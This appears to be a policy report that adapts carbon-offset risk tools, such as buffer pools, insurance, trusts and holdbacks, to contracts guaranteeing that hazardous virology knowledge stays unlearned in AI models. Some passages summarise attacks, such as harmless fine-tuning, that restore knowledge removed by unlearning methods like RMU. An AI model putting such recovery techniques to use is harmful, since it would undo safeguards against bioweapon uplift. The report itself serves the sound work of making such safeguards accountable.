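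Nature4Climate's *Reversal Risk Is Real, but So Are the Tools to Manage It* describes a panel of standard setters, scientists, developers and buyers who argued that pools cover the losses when individual projects fail, and that pools are improving. They have a point, because any credit in California's pool can cover any kind of loss, so using up the wildfire share doesn't empty the pool. Badgley and Cullenward themselves say their result doesn't mean the pool is about to collapse, and CARB still reported 28.3 million credits in the pool in 2025.

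However, a full pool today is weak evidence that the pool can back a guarantee for a century. The remaining credits also have to cover disease, drought and bankruptcy, and each new project adds forest that could burn as well as credits. The panel accepted that pools can't deal with losses after monitoring ends. According to the Climate Action Reserve, California is due to review its protocols by January 1, 2029, so it has time to change the rates.

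### Insurance

An insurance policy transfers the risk to an insurer in return for a premium. The project developer, the standards body or the buyer can take out the policy. Gupton and colleagues note that a developer can usually insure only against unavoidable reversals, because a policy that covered bad management would encourage it. Buyers don't manage the forest, so they can insure against both avoidable and unavoidable reversals.

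Private policies usually run for one to five years. An insurer that thinks the risk has grown can raise the premium or refuse to renew, which leaves the rest of a 40-year or 100-year commitment uncovered. An insurance payout in credits preserves the buyer's climate claim, but a cash payout does so only if the buyer spends it on new credits.

Since December 2025, Verra has let some projects use insurance or a dedicated fund instead of its buffer pool. The insurance must cover at least the number or value of the credits issued while the policy is in force. If carbon escapes, Verra marks the affected credits as reversed, and their holders can't sell or use them until the insurer or fund replaces them. Credits that are never replaced stay marked, so the buyer still bears the risk that the insurer or fund doesn't pay.

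Buffer pools are still the usual arrangement. Gupton and colleagues reviewed seven large standards bodies in April 2026 and found that all seven used pools, while only one was piloting insurance and one was piloting a trust fund.

### Trust funds and replacement purchases

A carbon trust fund collects a fee on each credit and invests it. An independent trustee spends the money on land management, monitoring or replacement credits. The trust can outlive the project, the developer and the buyer, so it suits long commitments better than a five-year insurance policy does.

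The size of the fee depends on how fast the fund grows compared with the price of credits. Let *P* be today's price of a replacement credit, *n* the number of years between replacements, and *r* the fund's yearly return above the growth in credit prices. To buy a replacement every *n* years indefinitely, the fund needs

$$F = \frac{P}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

for each credit. With a $30 credit, a 40-year commitment and a return of 3 percent, this comes to about $13. If the return is only 1 percent, the fee rises to about $61, twice the price of the credit. A trustee who is slightly too optimistic about returns could therefore run out of money, and the formula doesn't even allow for fires before the 40 years are up.

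Nature4Climate reports that the American Forest Foundation plans to pilot a trust of this kind, and that the foundation's own modelling suggests the trust would improve its business case by 15 to 30 percent. No such trust yet has a long record of paying for losses.

A buyer can also skip the intermediary and buy new credits whenever the old ones expire or the forest behind them burns. The UN's earlier carbon market used this approach for forests, issuing temporary credits that buyers had to replace on set dates. Demand was weak, and the EU banned the credits from its own market. The EU's carbon farming rules have since revived the idea, with units that expire when monitoring ends. Replacement continues only as long as the buyer remains solvent and willing to pay. Some buyers instead buy extra credits at the start and hope that enough survive.

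### What a pool needs, and whether unlearning provides it

A buffer pool can cover losses as promised if they are largely independent, observable and replaceable. Independence keeps the claims from all arriving at once. The standards body has to observe a loss to know what it owes, and the credits it cancels have to restore what the buyer lost.

Forests only partly meet the condition of independence. Fires that began in southern Borneo in August 2026 burned over 25 percent of Rimba Raya, the world's fifth-largest carbon project. Badgley (2026), in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*, notes that severe fires accompany almost every El Niño there. But Katingan, another large project in the region, looked relatively untouched, since distance and luck limit how much one drought can destroy.

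Neither protects models unlearned with the same method, because once someone publishes a better attack on that method, anyone can try it on all of them. Suppose 100 developers had used RMU and each paid 15 percent into a pool. The attacks that restored the RMU version of Zephyr-7B would probably have worked on many of the other models, and the pool could have covered only 15. Adding another 100 RMU models would not make the pool any safer.

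Reversals are also harder to observe in unlearning than in forestry. Satellites can detect a forest fire, but the accounts can still lag badly. After the Warm Springs project in Oregon burned in 2020, it had 23 months to submit a verified estimate of its carbon, but five years later Badgley could still find no public figure. CARB's reported balance left out the loss, which made the pool look about 10 percent larger than it was. Restoring a model in private leaves even less evidence, so a pool for unlearning would have to pay whenever a tester finds that recovery has become too easy.

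The standards body also has some incentive to underestimate losses. A 2026 draft of California's rules, which CFCC quoted in a public comment, would have had projects err toward overestimating the carbon left in the forest after a reversal, so that uncertainty took fewer credits out of the pool. The body that runs a pool for unlearning should therefore not measure its losses.

Unlearning most clearly fails the replaceability condition, because unlearning a second model doesn't make up for a restored copy of the first. Buying extra unlearning doesn't help either. If a foundation pays for unlearning in five models, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of staying secure, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent, and an attacker needs only one to fail.

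### Spreading the risk across methods

A pool could limit how many of its models use any one method. If its models were split equally among seven methods, one new attack would compromise at most a seventh of them, or about 14 percent. A 15 percent pool could just cover that loss, but not a second attack.

Spreading a pool's risk across methods assumes that an attack on one method leaves the others intact, and the evidence mostly contradicts this. Harmless fine-tuning fully restored models treated with RMU, NPO and refusal training, and Xiao and colleagues traced the weakness of several methods to the same high-variance directions. A pool covering seven methods that share a weakness is no more diversified against it than a pool covering one.

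Mixing unlearned models with models trained on filtered data would diversify the pool more, since harmless fine-tuning did not undo the effects of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. But cheaper computing makes both kinds of model easier to attack. If the pool also covered reteaching, a well-prepared public collection of virology papers would be another shared risk.

### Paying cash instead

A pool could also refund buyers in cash, so it would not need a spare unit. The foundation could spend its refund on better unlearning for the next model, and the developer of a hosted model could use a payment to repair the current one. For an open-weight model, cash would compensate the foundation, but the restored copies would stay in circulation.

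Holding the pool in cash doesn't protect it against many losses at once. Suppose 100 buyers each spend $1 million on unlearning and the pool collects 15 percent, or $15 million. If a new attack defeats the method used in 40 of the models, the pool owes $40 million and can pay only 37.5 cents on the dollar. A holdback would avoid this problem, because each buyer would keep its own money until its model passed the tests.

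### Insurance for an unlearned model

An insurer has more capital than a new pool, and parametric insurance would suit unlearning fairly well. It pays when a measurement, such as rainfall, crosses an agreed threshold, without waiting for a measured loss. Gupton and colleagues know of no carbon market that uses it. For a model, the trigger could be an agreed tester's finding that recovering the unlearned information now costs less than the contract's minimum.

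The short policy terms that make insurance awkward for forests would matter less for machine unlearning. If an open-weight model needs protection for only about a year, one policy can cover the whole period. A hosted model would need renewals, and the insurer could refuse to renew after a new attack appeared. The developer would then have to repair the model before getting cover again.

The policy would be hard to price because nobody has measured how fast recovery costs fall, so the insurer would have to guess the chance of a claim. It would also need a lot of capital. Suppose it insures 50 models for $1 million each, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing within a year. If the failures are independent, $17 million has a 99 percent chance of covering every claim. If all 50 models use the same method and fail together, the insurer needs the full $50 million and would have to charge higher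 premiums.

An ordinary liability policy for an AI developer would be a poor substitute, because it covers claims by people who say they were harmed. The foundation could lose everything it paid for without anyone making a claim. Before relying on any AI or cyber policy, it should check whether a failed test triggers payment, whether the policy excludes deliberate changes by outsiders, and whether the money goes to the funder or the developer. A policy that pays out based on a measured recovery cost would probably have to be custom-written.

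### A trust for hosted models

A trust fund has little time to grow over a one-year horizon, so it offers no particular advantage for an open-weight model. For a hosted model, it could pay for testing and repairs for as long as the developer keeps the weights. At the prices in the earlier testing example, a yearly test with new questions and five full-budget attacks would cost about $220,000, or $1.1 million over five years, before the tester's fees and any repairs.

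This use of a trust avoids the problem of replacement, because the money goes into keeping the same model secure. It also protects the funder if the developer runs short of cash or loses interest. But the trustee would need a contractual right to have the model tested and, if the developer failed, to control or destroy the weights. Otherwise, the trustee could be unable to spend the trust's money on the model.

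## Holdbacks, clawbacks and warranties

Buyers can also protect themselves without a pool or an insurer by controlling when they pay and what they can get back. Carbon removal contracts offer several models, though most assume that a faulty ton can be replaced.

### When the buyer pays and what it can get back

A warranty is a promise about the state of the model at delivery. It covers knowledge that the developer never removed, no matter when a test reveals it, but not anything that happens to the model after delivery.

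A holdback is part of the price that the buyer keeps until the model passes later tests. A clawback is the buyer's right to recover money it has already paid. A holdback is safer for the buyer, because a seller who owes a clawback may already have spent the money.

Under payment by period, the buyer pays for protection one quarter or one year at a time. The payments can look exactly like the release of a holdback, but they differ if the guarantee ends early through no one's fault, for example because a comparable open model has appeared. The buyer would then owe nothing for the remaining periods, whereas it would still owe the rest of a holdback, which is deferred payment for work the seller has already done.

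### Terms in carbon removal contracts

Under Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025), buyers pay a fixed price for each ton after delivery. Symbiosis, another buyers' group, expects the vast majority of its deals to work the same way. Buyers can pay up front for small early purchases. Latitude Media reports that Frontier's buyers did this in 2022 for their first purchase from Lithos, a company that spreads ground basalt on farmland, before Lithos signed a $57.1 million offtake.

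Payment on delivery protects the buyer against tons that never arrive, but not against carbon that escapes later. For faulty tons, Frontier relies on a warranty. The supplier promises that each ton is valid and meets the protocol, and repeats the promise on every delivery and invoice date. If the promise is false, the supplier must either provide replacement tons that the buyer accepts or refund the price. The same remedy applies if carbon escapes because the supplier broke the agreement.

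The template contains no express remedy for carbon that escapes through nobody's fault, but it requires the protocol to include a plan for reversals where appropriate, so the credit issuer's rules may fill the gap. A buyer might also argue that an escaped ton was never valid, because Frontier defines permanent storage as lasting at least 1,000 years. The supplier could reply that the warranty covers only the ton's condition on the day of delivery. An unlearning contract should settle in advance whether a later reversal breaches the warranty.

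The *Open Standard Carbon Removal Offtake Agreement (OSCAR)*, a template from the carbon removal market tracker CDR.fyi, has a similar replace-or-refund remedy. It also requires the supplier to cover losses if delivered credits are later disqualified or reduced, unless the buyer caused the problem. The wording may limit that coverage to third-party claims.

Other contracts deal with reversals more directly. Jena and Greenfogel (2025), in *Standardized CROAs*, compared six contract templates for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. One requires the seller to keep a "recourse pool" of credits for the whole durability period, which works like a holdback held in tons instead of money. Another gives the buyer different remedies for avoidable and unavoidable reversals.

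### Credits that expired

Payment by period has a precedent in the temporary credits of the Clean Development Mechanism, the UN's carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol. FAO describes two types. Short-term credits expired after five or eight years, in line with the protocol's commitment periods, and buyers could replace them with other temporary credits but eventually had to switch to permanent ones. Long-term credits expired after 30 years, and buyers had to replace them with permanent credits.

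This arrangement could pay landowners steadily for keeping carbon stored, without binding them for a century. But buyers had to find and pay for replacement credits, and demand was so weak that tree planting made up less than 1 percent of the mechanism's registered activities. The protocol's second commitment period ended in 2020 without a third, so nobody now enforces the duty to replace the credits.

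The foundation would be in a better position than those buyers because it has no legal duty to hold a permanent credit, so it can stop paying when protection fails. It could also borrow the idea of permanent replacement by paying for unlearning each quarter until the developer replaces the model with one trained on filtered data.

Tonne-year accounting, which the Climate Action Reserve allows for some projects, is another form of payment by period. In its simplest version, a project earns one hundredth of a credit for each year it stores a tonne. A project that commits to 30 years can receive 0.3 credits per tonne upfront, but must compensate for any reversal during that time. If the carbon escapes after the commitment ends, the project earns no more credits but keeps those it has. FAO objects that storing carbon for a few years and then releasing it leaves cumulative emissions unchanged.

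That objection is weaker for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Each quarter in which a hosted service gives no dangerous help has some value even if the protection later fails, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can wait until recovery becomes easy. Payment by period therefore suits hosted models better.

### A $10 million contract

Suppose the foundation agrees to pay $10 million for a hosted model without hazardous virology knowledge. It signs only with the developer, who hires the unlearning supplier and is responsible for the supplier's work. The foundation pays $4 million when the model passes the delivery test, and $0.5 million after each of 12 quarterly tests. Every fourth quarterly test is a full one, and the others can be short as long as they include attacks published since the last test.

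If the model fails the fifth test, in month 15, the foundation will have paid $6 million and still hold $4 million. It should stop paying immediately. The share of the $6 million it should recover depends on why the model failed, which the tester can investigate using the stored copy of the delivered file.

| What happened | Remedy | Recoverable from the $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never removed the knowledge, and a method known at delivery could have shown this | Refund | Up to $6 million |
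| The developer's own changes restored the knowledge | Repair at the developer's cost | Nothing if the repair works within 90 days, otherwise $2.67 million |
| A new method defeated an honest certificate | Repair if possible, otherwise a shared loss | Nothing if the repair works within 90 days, otherwise $1.33 million |
| The help came from another source | None, and payments continue | Nothing |

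If the contract promised removal and the developer only suppressed the knowledge, the developer should not keep any of the money, even if users of the service got no dangerous answers for a year. Suppression is a different and cheaper product. Keeping some of the money would be reasonable if the contract had promised only suppression.

The $2.67 million comes from treating the $4 million delivery payment as the price of three years' protection. The model passed four of its 12 quarterly tests, so two-thirds of that payment is unearned. The developer keeps the four later payments because it earned them by passing those tests.

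A new attack is harder to handle because it may show that the knowledge was in the delivered file all along. Strictly speaking, that is over-crediting, which would suggest a full refund. But an honest developer could not have found the flaw with the methods available at delivery. Frontier makes a similar allowance for suppliers by not applying protocol changes to tons already delivered.

The developer should not keep everything either. Some unlearning methods withstand new attacks better than others, and a developer who shares the loss has a reason to choose a more durable one. Splitting the unearned $2.67 million equally gives the $1.33 million in the table, but that split is arbitrary and the parties could negotiate another. The developer should keep its share only if it followed the agreed procedure and did not know about the weakness.

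### How much money has to be at risk

The contract should also make careless work unprofitable. Let *s* be what the developer saves by doing weak work, *q* the chance that a test exposes it, and *L* the sum the developer then loses. Weak work brings an average gain of *s* − *qL*. A risk-neutral developer, who cares only about the average result, has no financial reason to do it if

$$L \ge \frac{s}{q}$$

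If weak work saves the developer $1 million and has a 40 percent chance of discovery, the developer must stand to lose at least $2.5 million. With less at risk, the developer is better off on average doing weak work.

If the developer fails the fifth test, it loses the $4 million that the foundation still holds, so the holdback is enough by itself. But the holdback shrinks every quarter, to $2.5 million at the eighth test and $0.5 million at the twelfth. To keep $2.5 million at risk throughout, the foundation needs a clawback that starts at $0.5 million at the ninth test and rises to $2 million at the twelfth.

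Paying more toward the end would reduce the need for a clawback. FAO describes the same choice in tonne-year accounting, where larger early payments help projects that need money to start, and larger late payments encourage them to keep the carbon stored.

The refund for knowledge that was never removed is more than enough clawback, but only if the tester can tell weak work from bad luck. The developer should therefore keep records of the unlearning process for an auditor to inspect. If those records are missing, the contract should treat the work as weak.

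The formula also assumes that careful work never fails. If a careful developer has a chance *f* of the same loss, doing weak work raises the risk only by *q* − *f*, and the condition becomes

$$L \ge \frac{s}{q-f}$$

With *f* at 10 percent, the minimum rises from $2.5 million to $3.33 million. If the test fails careful and careless developers equally often, no penalty will encourage careful work.

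Nobody has measured *q* or *f* for unlearning, so the parties would have to estimate them. A developer with a reputation to protect also risks more than the contract price. Frontier's buyers may disclose reversals publicly without the supplier's consent, and the foundation should insist on the same right.

### Sellers who cannot pay

A clawback is worth only what the developer can pay. If the developer has $1 million left when the model fails, a claim for $6 million recovers at most $1 million. The threat of losing $6 million also has little effect on a developer who expects to be bankrupt by then.

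Frontier's buyers can terminate the agreement if a supplier becomes insolvent, but termination does not return money they have already paid. Bebbington explains that Frontier does not normally ask for collateral, because it seeks very limited damages and many suppliers are startups that would struggle to provide it. The template does include a form for a parent company to guarantee a supplier's obligations.

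A foundation could accept a simple clawback from a large, profitable developer, but it should ask a small one for a parent guarantee or hold back more of the price. In either case, an independent escrow agent should keep the withheld money, which also protects the developer if the foundation runs out of funds.

Insolvency also makes the clause on new owners more important, because somebody may buy the weights. The new owner should have to accept the developer's obligations in writing before receiving the weights, as Frontier requires when another company takes over a carbon project.

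### Disputes over a failed test

CDR.fyi lets a buyer withhold a payment it disputes in good faith, but the buyer owes interest if the payment turns out to be due. Frontier gives the two sides 30 days after their first meeting to settle a dispute, after which either side can take it to three arbitrators. Arbitrators can interpret a contract but are poorly placed to judge whether someone fine-tuned a model correctly, so the second tester the parties already agreed on for disputed tests should settle the technical result.

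This second test also reduces false alarms. Suppose a sound model has a 2 percent chance of failing any one test. Over 12 tests, the chance of at least one false failure is about 22 percent. If a second tester has to confirm each failure, and its errors are independent of the first tester's, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. It would fall less if both testers tended to make the same mistakes.

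A strict pass mark gives both sides a reason to fight over tiny differences in the score. The refund could instead rise steadily, from nothing at a recovered share of 20 percent to the full amount at 50 percent. At 35 percent, the foundation would get back half of its $6 million. One percentage point would then change the refund by $200,000 instead of $6 million.

### Sellers who discourage testing

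A holdback gives the developer a reason to get each test done, because it receives no money until the model passes. Under a clawback, however, the developer has already been paid, so it is better off if nobody looks for a problem.

The developer could delay access, limit what testers may do or threaten outside researchers under its terms of service. CDR.fyi lets buyers audit a project at most once a year during durability monitoring. That may suit a storage site, but it is too infrequent for a hosted model that changes every few weeks. If the developer blocks a test for more than 30 days, the contract should treat that as a failure. The developer should also promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed safety rules.

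The foundation could pay outsiders who find a successful attack and report it privately. If this raised the chance of discovering weak work from 40 to 60 percent, the sum at risk could fall from $2.5 million to $1.67 million, which would also help honest developers.

The developer's own staff may be the first to find a new attack, and a large clawback would encourage them to keep quiet. A developer that followed the agreed procedure, reports a weakness promptly and repairs the model should therefore keep the money it has received, but it should refund everything if it hides the weakness.

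### The liability cap

Sellers will want a limit on what they can lose. Suppose an honest developer spends $7 million to earn the $10 million, and has a 30 percent chance that a new attack defeats its work. If it had to give up the whole price when that happened, its average loss would be $3 million, which is all of its expected profit. To keep the same profit, it would have to charge about $14.3 million. Under the shared-loss terms, a failure at the fifth test costs it $5.33 million, including the payments it never receives, so its average loss would be $1.6 million.

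The buyer can argue that a low cap sets a price for cheating. The developer controls the work and knows more about its quality than any tester. A refund only returns money paid for something the buyer never received, so it doesn't punish the developer. The harm from a restored virology model could also far exceed $10 million.

Frontier's terms give the buyer some support. After a project starts operating, the general cap on a supplier's liability is the total contract value, but this cap does not apply to the replace-or-refund remedy or to suppliers who break their covenants or commit fraud, gross negligence or willful misconduct.

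The seller can answer that even a careful company can't stop someone from inventing a new attack, and that one attack could lead all its customers to make claims at once. A developer with ten contracts like this one would owe $60 million in full refunds after failing the fifth test, compared with $13.3 million under the shared-loss terms. Heavy liability may also attract the wrong sellers, because companies with nothing to lose would accept terms that a careful company with assets would refuse.

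Carbon buyers have taken this concern seriously. Bebbington says Frontier uses damages sparingly because some early technologies will inevitably fail, and large penalties would deter entrepreneurs and investors. Robert Höglund, a carbon removal adviser, told Latitude Media that the terms seem designed to help suppliers grow. Jena and Greenfogel found that some templates cap liability at a set amount, such as the price of one year's credits.

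If the developer could have prevented or discovered the failure, the buyer has the better case, and the contract should cap the developer's liability at the total it has been paid. If the attack is new, the developer has the better case, and the cap should be much lower. There should be no cap for fraud or deliberate concealment. Harm to the public is better left to liability law, since the money from a $10 million purchase could not cover it.

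### A proposed term sheet

The terms below are proposed for the $10 million contract and are not taken from an existing agreement. The open-weight version leaves more of the price to be paid at the end, because the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. It keeps at least $4 million at risk until the last test, so it meets the $2.5 million condition without a clawback.

| Term | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
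|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Three years, renewable while the developer serves the model or keeps the weights | One year from release |
| Warranty at delivery | The delivered file meets the agreed limit on recovered share and the minimum recovery cost | The same, for every file released, including quantized copies |
| Payment | $4 million at delivery, then $0.5 million after each of 12 quarterly tests | $4 million at release, $2 million after a test at month 6 and $4 million after a test at month 12 |
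| Extra tests | After any change to the weights or a materially new attack | Before any new version and after a materially new attack |
| Knowledge never removed, by methods known at delivery | Refund of up to everything paid; remaining payments stop | The same |
| Developer's own changes restore the knowledge | Withdraw the version and repair it within 90 days, or refund the unearned part of the delivery payment | Withdraw the version and refund the unearned part of the release payment, since copies may remain |
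| New method defeats an honest certificate | Repair within 90 days, or refund half of the unearned delivery payment, up to $2 million | Refund half of the unearned release payment, up to $2 million; remaining payments stop |
| Help from another source, or a full course of new training by an outsider | No clawback | No clawback |
| A comparable open model appears with the knowledge intact | The guarantee and later payments end | The guarantee ends and the developer receives the remaining holdback |
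| Blocked test | Counts as a failure after 30 days | The same, if the developer withholds files or records |
| Security | Escrow for held money; a parent guarantee if the developer is small | Escrow for held money |
| Disputes | A second tester decides the result, and arbitrators decide what the contract means | The same |
| Liability cap | Total paid, or $2 million for a new method; no cap for fraud or concealment | The same |
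| End of the guarantee | Renew, or withdraw the model and delete the weights | No further duty |

The two versions treat a comparable open model differently because the hosted developer sells protection by the quarter, while the open-weight developer has finished its main work by the release date. The hosted version also needs a rule for ending the guarantee. Arcusa and Hagood found that carbon standard-setters have difficulty safely ending the responsibility for monitoring. A developer can avoid the problem by deleting the weights, though few would delete a valuable model without extra payment.
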